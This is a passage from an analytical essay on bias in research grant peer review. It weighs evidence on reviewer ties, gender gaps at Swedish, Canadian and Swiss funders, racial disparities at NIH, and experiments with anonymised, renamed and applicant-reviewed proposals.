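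This multiple became famous, but it is an unreliable way to express the result. It is large mainly because the reviewers gave little credit for publications, with 40 impact points worth only 0.13 points of competence. If they had given twice as much credit, the same gap between men and women would have equalled 32 impact points instead of 64. Impact points are also a crude measure of what reviewers value, so the regression probably underestimates the credit they gave and inflates the multiple further.

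The evidence for the gap in scores is stronger. Adjusting for output and the other factors reduced the gap only slightly, from 0.25 points to 0.21, 0.23 or 0.24, depending on the measure of output. Three other measures of output did not yield a model that could predict scores. Still, each committee had only about ten applicants, so the regression had few closely matched men and women to compare.

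### Why recusal did not remove the bonus

The council did not let members score applicants they had ties to, and committees recorded each case. About 12 per cent of the women and 13 per cent of the men had such a tie. These applicants had more impact points on average than the others, which would have raised their scores anyway. The other members gave them a further 0.22 points, as much as an extra 67 impact points would have added. Wennerås and Wold concluded that the supposedly neutral members had compensated for their colleague's absence.

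If the tied member had voted and the other four had been strictly neutral, the tied member would have had to inflate the applicant's score by 1.1 points out of 4 to raise the average of the five scores by 0.22. Recusal prevents this, but the remaining members produced the same increase by each favouring the applicant slightly.

Recusal removes one member's vote but doesn't change anyone's relationships. When a member declares a tie, the others learn whose student or colleague they are judging. They may sit with that member for years, and their own students will apply too, so they have reason to be kind to the applicant. They may also favour the applicant without intending to, because a reviewer who respects a colleague may think better of the people that colleague has chosen to work with.

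This last possibility also raises a doubt about the finding. If committee members choose good people to work with, a tie is some evidence of merit, and counting papers may miss part of it. Wennerås and Wold replied that the committees had already rewarded these applicants for their better publications, and that someone who does equally good work outside a prestigious group deserves the same score. Judging from the percentages, only about 14 applicants had ties, so the result needed repeating.

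Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis with applications that Sweden's medical research council handled in 2004. They found that a tie to a reviewer added about 15 per cent to an applicant's score, for both men and women.

In Canada, ties were much more common and seemed to matter less. In two thirds of the 11,624 applications that the health funder CIHR received from 2012 to 2014, at least one of the 10 to 15 committee members declared a conflict of interest. These members left during the discussion and scoring. Their committees still scored the applications 0.09 points higher than those without a declared conflict, on a scale that ended at 4.9, after adjustment for the applicant's citation record and past success at winning grants. This difference is small, but funded and unfunded applications often differed by less than 0.1. Some of it may reflect the quality of the applicant's university,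 which the adjustment did not cover, because large, strong universities are more likely to have someone on the committee.

Applicants with a tie scored higher in all three sets of records, which come from two countries and span almost twenty years. The size of the advantage is less certain, and none of the analyses fully separates the effect of loyalty from that of merit.

Funders can weaken such ties by looking for reviewers abroad. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025), in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*, examined 39,280 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation, whose policy is to do this, and could trace only 88 to Swiss institutions. Foreign reviewers are less likely to work with the applicants or with each other. Whether this shrinks the bonus is unknown, and a Swiss panel still makes the recommendation.

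### Favouritism or better information

A stricter conflict-of-interest rule might exclude everyone who works on the same problem as the applicant. These reviewers may favour their own field, but they are also the most likely to know whether a proposal is good. The economist Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, set out to measure both effects in 93,558 applications for NIH's standard research grant from 1992 to 2005. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

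Li needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications too. Applicants for these grants have usually done so much of the research already that they publish it whether or not they win. She therefore measured quality by the citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so an applicant whom several panel members have cited may win on merit. To separate connections from merit, Li used the fact that NIH panels have both permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members. Those cited by more permanent members had more influential connections but were not necessarily better scientists. As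 a check, she compared the same applicant's results at different meetings.

Favouritism and better information leave different traces in the results. These invented chances of funding show how, with quality marked as 1, 2 or 3:

| | No related reviewer | Favouritism only | Better information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1) | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Middling (2) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
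| Strong (3) | 30% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Average quality of funded proposals | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 2.40 |

Favouritism raises every related applicant's chance by the same amount, however good the proposal. Better information helps strong proposals and hurts weak ones. Li's regression estimates the two separately:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × related + d × (related × quality)

If quality is measured relative to the average, c measures favouritism and d measures information. Both are 5 percentage points in the last column of the table. The quality of funded proposals in that column would average 2.50 without favouritism. Favouritism lowers that average, but it is still higher than it would be with no related reviewer.

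Li found both effects at NIH. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3 per cent, as much as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. When at least one permanent member was related to the applicant, funding decisions were over 50 per cent more sensitive to the application's quality. She estimated that treating these applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2 to 3 per cent.

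Her theoretical model explains why a panel would listen to someone it knows to be biased. Suppose that the panel wants to fund proposals worth at least 70 points, and a related reviewer recommends every proposal that seems worth at least 65. The panel will fund some proposals it shouldn't, but it should still follow the advice as long as the recommended proposals are worth more than 70 on average. If the reviewer's standard falls too low for that, the panel should ignore the advice, and it then loses the benefit of the reviewer's knowledge.

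The two effects are closely balanced. Li's 2013 draft said that the benefits of expertise "tend to dominate" the costs of bias, but the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), says only that they "weakly dominate". Her measure may also overstate how well the panels judge proposals. As she acknowledges, established scientists may attract citations simply for being established, in which case some favouritism towards them would look like good judgement.

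*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers whose own work was closer to the applicant's subject gave harsher evaluations. Perhaps they noticed more faults, and felt less loyalty because they did not know whose proposal it was.

Citing someone's work is also a much weaker tie than having supervised them, so while Li's results are a reason not to exclude everyone in an applicant's field, they do not show that supervisors should vote on their former students. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she warns against rules so strict that people who work closely together cannot review each other, because "you lose too much information". The Swedish committees may have had both problems, lost information and bias, since they excluded the member who knew the applicant's work best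 but the goodwill of that member's colleagues remained.

More than average quality is at stake. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a field that looks like a club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions before they apply. None of her estimates include the research those students would have done.

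### Women's scores elsewhere

The Swedish finding on sex has held up less well than the one on personal ties. In the 2004 applications, the gap had reversed, with women scoring about 10 per cent higher than men with similar records. The 1997 study may have helped cause this change. The council drastically revised its criteria for postdoctoral posts the following year, according to The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions*. The applicants also differed, as those in 2004 were more established scientists seeking grants to lead a project.

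Ceci and Williams, in *Understanding current causes of women's underrepresentation in science*, point out that the study's influence cannot explain why other funders showed no such bias at about the same time. Men and women had about the same success rate in nearly 3,000 applications to two British funders from 1993 to 1996. The women who won project grants had published 11.2 papers on average, and the men 13.8. These averages are only a rough guide to what a borderline applicant needed, but they are hard to reconcile with women having to publish far more than men. In Canada, where about 8,000 applications were analysed, 26.6 per cent of men and 25.4 per cent of women succeeded in the largest programme.

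Equal success rates do not prove equal treatment. If the women who apply have stronger records than the men, they should succeed more often, and equal rates would be a sign of bias. *The selection of talent as a group process* notes that many of the studies Ceci and Williams relied on in their review had no data on applicants' performance. The science blog Absolutely Maybe calls the review "a very shaky house of cards".

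Later work with larger samples still mostly supports them. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2011), in *Gender differences in peer reviews of grant applications*, analysed 10,023 reviews of 2,331 proposals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The applicant's sex had no significant effect on the outcome, regardless of the reviewer's sex or whether the applicant or the funder had chosen the reviewer. Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023), in *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, describe their review as an adversarial collaboration, one between researchers who start from opposing views. According to the website Women of Color, they found that women and men have equal chances of winning grants.

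### Judging the scientist or the science

The Swedish awards were fellowships, which mainly support a person, while most of the contrary evidence concerns grants for projects. *The selection of talent as a group process* cites a 2009 reanalysis of earlier data that found no sex difference for grants but one favouring men for fellowships. In the 1995 scores, too, the gap was widest for the applicant's competence and narrowest for the relevance of the research. The pattern has exceptions. Ceci and Williams describe two Canadian awards for people. Men did better in one for trainees, by 16.3 to 12.9 per cent, but women did slightly better in a more prestigious one for new PhDs.

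A change of rules at CIHR let researchers test the idea. From 2014 the funder replaced its traditional grants with two programmes. In the Project programme, the proposed research idea and methods made up 75 per cent of the score, and the team's expertise and resources made up 25 per cent. The Foundation programme funded "people, not projects". In its first stage, 75 per cent of the score was for the applicant's leadership, productivity and contributions, and 25 per cent for a one-page summary of the research. Only applicants who passed this stage sent in a full proposal.

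In *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019) compared men's and women's success in 23,918 applications from 2011 to 2016, adjusting for age and field. Overall, 15.8 per cent of applications succeeded.

| | Women's success rate compared with men's | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional grants | 0.9 points lower | 2.0 lower to 0.2 higher |
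| Project programme | 0.9 points lower | 3.2 lower to 1.4 higher |
| Foundation programme | 4.0 points lower | 6.7 lower to 1.3 lower |

The gap was widest where reviewers concentrated on the applicant rather than the research, which is not what we would expect if women had been proposing weaker research. In an earlier version of the paper, *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), the researchers traced the Foundation gap to the first stage. They concluded that women lose out because reviewers judge them less favourably as scientists, and advised funders to assess the science instead. NIH's decision to stop scoring applicants' expertise fits that advice.

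The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The Foundation gap was significantly wider than the gap for traditional grants, but the natural comparison is between the two new programmes. Their gaps differed by 3.1 points, and if the two estimates are treated as independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Applicants also chose which programme to enter, within limits that depended partly on when their existing grants ran out.

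The more serious weakness in the evidence is that Witteman and colleagues had no publication records. The Foundation programme told reviewers to reward productivity, and men publish more on average, so even unprejudiced reviewers who applied that criterion could have produced a gap between men and women. Training reviewers would not remove a gap caused by what the funder chose to reward or by the unequal careers behind the records. But "leadership" is vaguer than a count of papers, and leaves more room for prejudice or for the shifting standards that the police-chief experiments were meant to detect.

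CIHR's scores from 2012 to 2014 come with publication records, but they only partly fill the gap. In applied health research, a woman who had won half of her past applications had a predicted score of 3.75, while a man with the same success rate had 3.82. A man needed a past success rate of only 23 per cent to get 3.75. Like the Swedish figure of 2.6, that comparison exaggerates the difference between the sexes, because past success added so little to a score. The predictions also assume the average h-index for each sex, 7.9 for men and 5.5 for women, so some of the 0.07-point difference may be due to the man's citations.

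After the period that Witteman and colleagues studied, CIHR asked Foundation reviewers to take training on unconscious bias. It also guaranteed that a proportionate number of women would pass the first stage if the training failed. Men and women then succeeded equally often, but because of the guarantee, this result does not show whether the training worked.

The Swiss reviews contain no sign of hostility to women. Müller and colleagues had people label 3,000 sentences from the reviews, trained language models on the labels and used them to classify 1.3 million more. About 43 per cent of the sentences in an average review were positive and 17 per cent negative. Reviews of women's proposals were slightly more positive than reviews of men's. A warmer tone does not necessarily mean better treatment, however, since a reviewer who expects less of an applicant may praise the same work more warmly.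 Women's proposals may also have been slightly better.

Later evidence does not support the claim that women must be 2.6 times as productive as men to win research money. The figure came from one round of one council's fellowships, and much larger studies of project grants have found little or no difference between men and women. The 1995 scores may still have been biased, since a later absence of bias is not evidence about those 11 committees. A narrower claim, that women do worse when reviewers score the person, remains plausible but unproven. To test it properly, researchers would need both the first-stage scores and the applicants' publication records from a programme like Foundation.

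## The funding gap between Black and white applicants at the US National Institutes of Health

Researchers have studied race at NIH even more closely than sex at the Swedish and Canadian funders. They have followed applications through each stage of review and changed or removed the names on real proposals. But it is still unclear how much of the gap between Black and white applicants comes from reviewers.

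The economist Donna Ginther and colleagues first measured the gap in 2011. They analysed 83,188 applications that scientists with PhDs made between 2000 and 2006 for the R01, NIH's standard research grant. Only 1,149 came from Black scientists, who won 185 grants, as Kaiser (2011) reported in *NIH Uncovers Racial Disparity in Grant Awards*. At white applicants' success rate, they would have won 337.

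Later work found a gap of about the same proportions. The table adds figures from *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) and *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020).

| Applications from | Black applicants' success rate | White applicants' success rate | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | 16.1% | 29.3% | 55% |
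| 2011–2015 | 10.7% | 17.7% | 60% |
| 2014–2016 | 10.2% | 18.5% | 55% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Ginther's team left out renewals and counted an application and its revisions as one.

More recent figures are for people rather than applications, which makes the success rates higher because many people apply more than once. In 2022 about 850 Black scientists applied for R01s or similar grants and just over 250 won one, according to *Black women in HIV research*. That is about 30 per cent, up from 23 per cent in 2021, when 175 of 775 succeeded. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) say in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* that the gap has narrowed in recent years but not closed.

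### What an applicant's record explains

Ginther's team adjusted for education, training, employer, previous grants, experience of reviewing for NIH, publications and citations. This reduced the gap from 13.2 percentage points to 10.4.

The 10.4 points may not all be the effect of prejudice, because a regression removes only the differences that researchers have measured, and only as well as they have measured them. Black applicants had published nearly as many papers as white applicants (13.7 against 14.3), but other researchers had cited their work about half as often (40 citations against 78). Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018), in *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, used the short CVs that applicants submit to account for academic rank, grants from other funders and other scholarly activities, but the gap did not change. Prakash and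 colleagues attributed roughly half of the gap to publication records, which they measured by the number of papers, the journals they appeared in and how often others cited them.

Adjusting for past grants and papers can also hide unfairness. If earlier panels were prejudiced, Black scientists would have won fewer grants and had less money to produce papers. The regression would then treat the results of that prejudice as a fair reason for rejecting them again. Adjustment alone therefore cannot show whether a gap is fair.

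One early explanation was that white scientists had better access to mentors and collaborators, who helped them write better applications. The biologist Richard Morimoto objected in Kaiser's report that Hispanic scientists should then have faced a gap too, but they did not after adjustment. However, Hispanic applicants had more papers and citations on average than white applicants, so they may not have lacked that access.

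### Where the gap opens

Hoppe and colleagues followed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 to find the stages at which Black and white applicants fared differently. Black scientists submitted about 84 per cent as many applications per person as white scientists, partly because more of them were early in their careers or worked at institutions with little NIH money. Panels discussed their applications 77 per cent as often as those from white scientists. Among discussed applications, the average final score was 38.4 for Black scientists and 35.2 for white scientists, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst).

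The leaders of NIH's institutes, who make the final decisions, do not seem to widen the gap. Among applications ranked between the 15th and 24th percentiles, where leaders have the most discretion, they funded 25.2 per cent of those from Black scientists and 26.6 per cent of those from white scientists. Ginther's team had found that Black applicants were less likely to revise and resubmit a rejected application. Hoppe and colleagues found no significant difference in resubmission between Black and white applicants with similar scores, which suggests that poor scores had discouraged Black applicants from trying again.

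In a sample from 2014 to 2016, panels discussed 56.4 per cent of white scientists' applications and 43.9 per cent of Black scientists'. Reviewers give preliminary scores before the panel meets. Prakash and colleagues estimated that if both groups had the same distribution of preliminary overall scores, the gap in discussion would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of just under 3 points either way. Giving both groups the same mix of career stages, degrees and institutions would hardly change the gap.

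These estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check, and the main result is not surprising, since NIH uses preliminary scores to decide which applications to discuss. But the result does show that the gap arises before the group meets, so conformity, anchoring on colleagues' scores and the other hazards of group discussion cannot explain it.

### Choice of topic

Hoppe and colleagues also proposed a new explanation, that Black scientists tend to propose studying subjects that NIH funds less often. They used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by wording. Eight topics contained 37.5 per cent of all applications from Black scientists, and six of the eight had award rates significantly below average. Typical words in them were "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "psychosocial". Across all 150 topics, award rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for a topic on ovaries and fertility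 to 28.7 per cent for one on the sense of smell.

Research topic accounted for just over 20 per cent of the funding gap after adjustment for applicants' achievements and other factors. *Institute and Center Award Rates and Funding Disparities* (2020) clarifies that this share applies only to applications that panels discussed. Topic had little or no effect on whether a panel discussed an application, so it cannot explain the disparity at that stage, which contributes most to the gap. White scientists working on the less successful topics also won fewer grants than average, but still did better than Black scientists on the same topics.

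Michael Lauer, an NIH official who had worked on that paper, soon revised its interpretation. NIH's grants come from 24 institutes and centres, each with its own budget, so the same score can be enough for a grant at one but not at another. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 96,697 applications that were new to NIH. Half of those from Black scientists were on just 15 topics, which the table compares with the rest.

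| | 15 topics most common among Black applicants | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed by the panel | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Median score, if discussed (lower is better) | 40 | 39 |
| Funded | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Reviewers treated the two sets of topics almost alike. The difference in funding came mainly from which institutes received the applications. The National Eye Institute, where Black scientists submitted fewer than 1 per cent of applications, funded 15.5 per cent of those it received. The institute for minority health, where they submitted 15 per cent, funded 6.2 per cent. Once Lauer and colleagues allowed for each institute's award rate, topic no longer predicted funding.

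Even so, neither topics nor budgets explain most of the racial gap. In the regressions, controlling for topic reduced the estimated disadvantage of Black applicants by 5 per cent, and controlling for the institute's award rate reduced it by 14 per cent. Hoppe's estimate for topic was much higher, at 20 per cent, because the two teams used different applications and adjustments.

### Is it bias to prefer some topics?

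In *Research topic contributes to persistent gap in NIH research grants* (2019), Hoppe and colleagues report that reviewers preferred topics whose methods are tightly controlled and give precise results. A defender of the reviewers would call this a judgement of merit. An experiment on mice can hold nearly everything constant, but a trial of a health programme in a neighbourhood can't, so a funder that asks for rigour can expect the trial to score lower whether the applicant is Black or white. Hoppe and colleagues themselves allow that the preference may reflect widely shared views about which research has more scientific value.

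Critics can reply that shared views may be wrong. NIH also asks reviewers to judge importance, and it exists to improve health. Reviewers who judge every field by laboratory standards will undervalue research on why some people get ill and why some get treated. If most reviewers trained in laboratories, every panel will make this mistake. Hoppe and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which low funding leaves a topic with fewer resources, which weakens the next round of applications. Black scientists would be harmed more because they are more likely to choose these topics, even if no reviewer were prejudiced against them.

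Award rates cannot settle whether a preference for some topics reflects bias or merit. The preference is bias if it departs from what the funder says it wants. To find out, a funder would have to state how much it values an advance in basic biology relative to a fall in blood pressure across a city, and then check whether reviewers apply that value.

Lauer's results shift the question from reviewers towards whoever sets the budgets. When an institute lacks the money to fund a proposal whose score would have won funding at another institute, it has not judged the proposal less worthy. Giving minority health a small budget is a policy choice that reforming review panels would not change.

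### What the criterion scores show

Reviewers could also produce a gap through commensuration bias, by weighting the same criterion scores differently for Black and white applicants. Erosheva and colleagues looked for this bias.

They matched 890 applications from Black scientists, made between 2014 and 2016, with 1,676 from white scientists of the same sex, ethnicity, career stage and type of degree. The matched applications also came from the same area of science and from institutions with similar NIH funding. Matching narrowed the gap in award rates, to 11.6 per cent for Black applicants and 15.4 per cent for white applicants, but Black applicants' preliminary overall scores were still 0.47 points worse on the nine-point scale, where 1 is best. Adjusting for further details, such as the applicant's funding history and the amount requested, cut this difference to 0.35 points.

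Erosheva and colleagues then also controlled for the five criterion scores that reviewers gave at the time, and the gap fell to 0.01 points. On average, reviewers gave Black and white applicants with the same criterion scores nearly the same overall score. A poor score for approach (the methods) worsened Black applicants' overall scores slightly more, but differences in the weighting of other criteria mostly offset this. The net effect rarely reached a tenth of a point.

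This is good evidence against unequal weighting, but it doesn't show whether the criterion scores were fair. Suppose a reviewer averages the scores for importance and rigour, and a Black scientist's proposal deserves a 3 for each. Out of prejudice, the reviewer gives it a worse score, 4, for rigour, so its overall score is 3.5. A white scientist whose proposal deserves a 3 for importance and a 4 for rigour also gets 3.5. A comparison of applicants with equal criterion scores would find no difference between these two, although prejudice worsened the Black scientist's overall score by half a point.

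Reviewers may form an overall impression first and then choose criterion scores to justify it, in which case the criterion scores would account for the gap however it arose. Black applicants scored worse on all five criteria. The difference was largest on approach, where they averaged 4.75 and a random sample of white applicants averaged 4.12 (lower scores are better). Erosheva and colleagues list prejudice, choice of topic, publication records and unequal mentoring as possible causes, but they cannot separate these with their data.

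The breadth of the gap matters because NIH's 2025 reform ended numerical scores only for the applicant and the institution. Prakash and colleagues simulated this change by converting the old scores on those two criteria to pass or fail. Under the thresholds they thought realistic, the gap in how often applications were discussed hardly changed. Reviewers may behave differently under the new rules than the old scores suggest.

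### The same proposals under different names

The most direct test of whether reviewers respond to race is to change only the applicant's apparent race. *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes such an experiment. The 412 scientists whose scores Forscher and colleagues used to estimate reliability took part in it.

The 48 R01 proposals came from 12 areas of science. NIH had funded half of them on the first attempt and initially rejected the other half. Their average final scores were 1.9 and 3.9, respectively. The team replaced each applicant's name with invented names that earlier research had shown Americans associate with a particular race and sex, such as Greg, Kristin, Jamal and Latoya. They changed the name throughout the proposal, including in reference lists and letters of support, but kept the applicant's institution.

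Each reviewer received 300 dollars to score three proposals on NIH's forms. Two appeared to come from white men and the third from a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Of the reviewers, 58 per cent had served on an NIH panel. The table shows how each group's overall scores differed from those white men received for the same proposals.

| Apparent applicant | Difference from a white man, in points | Margin of error |
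|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.11 better | 0.40 better to 0.15 worse |
| Black man | 0.13 worse | 0.13 better to 0.40 worse |
| Black woman | 0.15 better | 0.44 better to 0.13 worse |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Forscher and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They set half a point as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and for all three groups the data ruled out a difference of that size or larger in either direction. The team then analysed the data in 4,536 other defensible ways, and 99.7 per cent of the resulting estimates showed no significant bias in favour of white or male applicants. The written critiques contained similar proportions of praise and criticism for every group.

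Half a point is a high threshold, however. It exceeds the entire 0.47-point gap that Erosheva and colleagues found between matched applicants, and they consider 0.3 points enough to matter near a funding line. For Black men, the experiment's margin of error includes a penalty of 0.3 points. The average effect for Black men and Black women combined is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of very roughly 0.2 points either way. By that estimate, reviewers' reactions to a name could still explain about half, but not all, of the 0.35-point gap that remained after Erosheva and colleagues' fuller adjustment.

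Another reason for caution is that NIH eventually funded every project in the sample. None of the proposals was hopeless, and prejudice might have a larger effect on weaker ones. Forscher and colleagues answer that their two groups of proposals were two points apart and that bias did not vary with quality. This answer is reasonable for proposals near a funding line, where a small bias could change the outcome.

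The study also lacked a panel discussion, because the team never held the conference call that reviewers expected. Forscher and colleagues claim only that initial reviews show little bias, and accept that bias could enter during discussion or when institutes make their decisions. Initial reviews are still the right place to test for bias, because much of the real gap already appears in them.

The objection that reviewers may have guessed the study's purpose is harder to answer, because they knew they were in a study that used altered proposals. The team replaced five people who said they had worked out the aim and 13 who recognised the original researchers, and excluded another 34 who had discovered, or probably discovered, that a name was fictitious. Reviewers who guessed the aim but didn't say so remained in the sample. Forscher and colleagues reply that other experiments have detected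 discrimination among academics who knew they were being studied. They also gave no reviewer more than one proposal from someone who was not a white man. Still, the large replication of the police-chief experiment suggests that fear of looking prejudiced can change how people score.

Invented names also have no reputation. Reviewers may have heard a real applicant's talks or hired the applicant's former students. If white scientists benefit more from being known, an experiment that uses invented names will not detect that advantage.

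### Taking the names out

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes an NIH experiment that bears on reputation. It used 400 real applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar scores and characteristics, and 400 drawn at random from other white scientists. Staff removed names, institutions and other clues to identity from a copy of each application. Three reviewers scored each original, and three others scored the redacted copy.

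| Average overall score (1 is best) | Original | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| Matched white applicants | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Random white applicants | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Removing applicants' identities roughly halved the gap, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. In the main test, which compared Black applicants with matched white applicants, the change in the gap could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.17), but it was statistically significant in a secondary comparison with the random sample of white applicants. Even after redaction, reviewers identified 28 per cent of Black applicants as Black, down from 58 per cent, and named the exact applicant or research group about one time in five.

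Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. White applicants may have benefited from a halo effect, in which a good name or a famous institution made everything in the proposal look better. Or the redaction may have damaged proposals that relied on the reader knowing who wrote them. A leading expert on a technique might describe it briefly, trusting that reviewers know the name, and more of the established scientists are white. If the second explanation is right, applicants would soon learn to write differently and the effect would fade.

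If the halo explanation is right, the lack of improvement in Black applicants' own scores does not show that the review was fair to them. Applicants compete for grants, so an undeserved bonus for some harms the rest as much as a penalty would.

Matching applications by score can also be misleading. In this experiment, NIH's reviewers had given the two matched sets the same average score, yet the white scientists' applications did better when new reviewers read the originals. Nakamura and colleagues think the reason was regression to the mean. White applicants scored better on average at NIH, so the team had to pick white applications with unusually poor scores to match the Black ones. Some of those had been scored by harsh reviewers and did better when others read them.

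The two experiments' results are compatible. Forscher's team varied the race suggested by applicants' names and found little effect, while Nakamura's team removed all identifying information and may have found a larger one. Together, the results suggest that reviewers may react less to race itself than to reputation and institution, which are more likely to favour white scientists, though the evidence that reputation affects reviewers is still weak.

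### Judging reviewers by what happened later

Another method, the outcome test, compares what scientists achieve with their grants. If panels demand more of Black applicants, Black scientists who narrowly win grants must have better proposals than white scientists who narrowly win them, and should achieve more.

The comparison must be limited to proposals that were only just funded, because averages across all funded proposals can mislead. Suppose that a panel funds every proposal worth at least 70 points, whoever submits it. Half of group A's funded proposals are worth 72 and half 90, while half of group B's are worth 72 and half 80. Group A's average is 81 and group B's is 76, so someone comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that group A had faced a higher bar. The averages differ only because group A's strongest proposals are worth more than group B's, and the funding of those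 proposals was never in doubt. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, and comparing only borderline cases reduces it.

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) applied the test to papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. They asked whether authors from prestigious institutions, rich Western countries or all-male teams got the benefit of the doubt, but did not study race. ICLR suits the method because it publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Of 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, 10,416 had scores close to the threshold, where a senior researcher called an area chair decides.

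Among borderline papers with equal scores, chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. That alone does not prove bias, because chairs also read the papers and may notice quality that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore would conclude that a group had faced a higher bar only if its papers had both a lower acceptance rate at equal scores and better results afterwards. They measured results by citations, originality and where rejected papers were eventually published.

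No group showed both signs of discrimination, which were lower acceptance rates than others with equal scores and more citations after acceptance. Papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than others with the same scores. Accepted papers by authors outside rich Western countries received more citations, which would have indicated discrimination under a simple outcome test, but chairs had accepted these authors' papers at least as often as others with equal scores.

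An outcome test that finds no difference does not show that the chairs ignored where authors work. ICLR hides authors' names, but authors may post their papers online before the decision. The disadvantage for less prestigious institutions was 3.4 points among papers that were already online and 0.2 points among the rest. Chairs may have recognised the authors and treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If it is an accurate sign, borderline papers from both groups will do equally well later, and the test will find no difference. The chairs would still be judging people by where they work, which hiding names is supposed to prevent.

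The measure of success can also be biased, since papers from famous institutions may attract extra citations. If other scientists similarly overlook Black scientists' work, a panel could hold Black applicants to a higher standard and their grants would still appear to produce no more than anyone else's.

NIH would find the test harder to run than ICLR did. A rejected paper already exists and can be published elsewhere, but a rejected project may never be carried out, so its results depend as much on the missing money as on the proposal. The sample would also be small, because only about 110 of the 1,015 applications from Black scientists in Erosheva's data won a grant, and only some of those were borderline.

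## Applicants and language models as judges

Some funders are changing who reviews proposals instead of removing applicants' names, partly because they struggle to find enough reviewers. Applications to major funders have risen by an average of 57 per cent since 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

One response is distributed peer review, in which everyone who applies to a funding call also scores some of the other proposals. Its inventors suggested it in 2009 for sharing out telescope time. Another response is to have a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, do some of the scoring. Neither method needs a meeting, so both help show how much of a panel's difficulty in staying neutral comes from the meeting itself.

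### Two selections from the same 140 proposals

In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran distributed review and a panel side by side. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the trial. The foundation commissioned the evaluation, and several of its staff co-wrote it. The call invited interdisciplinary projects in the humanities and social sciences, and reviewers did not see the applicants' names in either process.

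For the panel process, staff first removed about half of the 140 proposals. Two of the eight panellists read each of the remaining 70, and the panel met to discuss the 42 that had received at least one A. For distributed review, 323 applicants and co-applicants scored four or five proposals each on a nine-step scale from C− to A+, which gave nearly every proposal ten reviews. The foundation dropped each proposal's highest and lowest scores and ranked the proposals by the average of the rest. It had promised to fund the winners of both processes.

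The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, with three in common. Two random draws of those sizes from 140 proposals would share about 0.8 on average (10 × 11 / 140), and would share three or more only about 3 per cent of the time. The overlap is therefore probably not luck, but 15 of the 18 winning proposals won under only one of the two processes.

The two processes agreed better on what to reject, as the progress of the applicants' ten choices through the panel process shows.

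| Stage of the panel process | Proposals left | Applicants' choices left, if chance decided | Applicants' choices actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortlist | 70 | 5 | 9 |
| Panel discussion | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Recommended for funding | 11 | 0.8 | 3 |

Eight of the applicants' choices reached the meeting, and the panel picked three of them among its eleven winners. Drawing eleven winners at random from the 42 discussed proposals would have included 2.1 of those eight on average. With such small numbers, the difference is hard to tell from chance. Ordinary panels that review the same proposals show a similar pattern.

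Nobody yet knows which selection was better, because the projects have not had time to produce results. Neither the panel's choices nor the applicants' can be treated as the correct ones.

Butters and colleagues also estimated how many of the applicants' ten winners would win again if the process were repeated. They built 500 new sets of reviews by drawing at random from the real ones, so that some reviews counted more than once and others not at all, and ranked the proposals using each set. On average, 5.49 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won every time, and 74 per cent won at least once. The figure for a real repeat is probably lower than 5.49, because each new set reused the original reviews, and fresh reviewers would differ more. Much of the disagreement with the panel may therefore come from variation in the applicants' reviews, which would change many of the winners if distributed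 review were repeated.

### What independent scores leave in

One panellist told Butters and colleagues that a panel makes a "social decision", unlike a reviewer working alone. Another said that one difficult person can "make an entire panel fail in their neutrality or fairness". Panellists also mentioned dominant personalities and motivation that faded during the day, but many valued the discussion for the concerns and perspectives it brought out.

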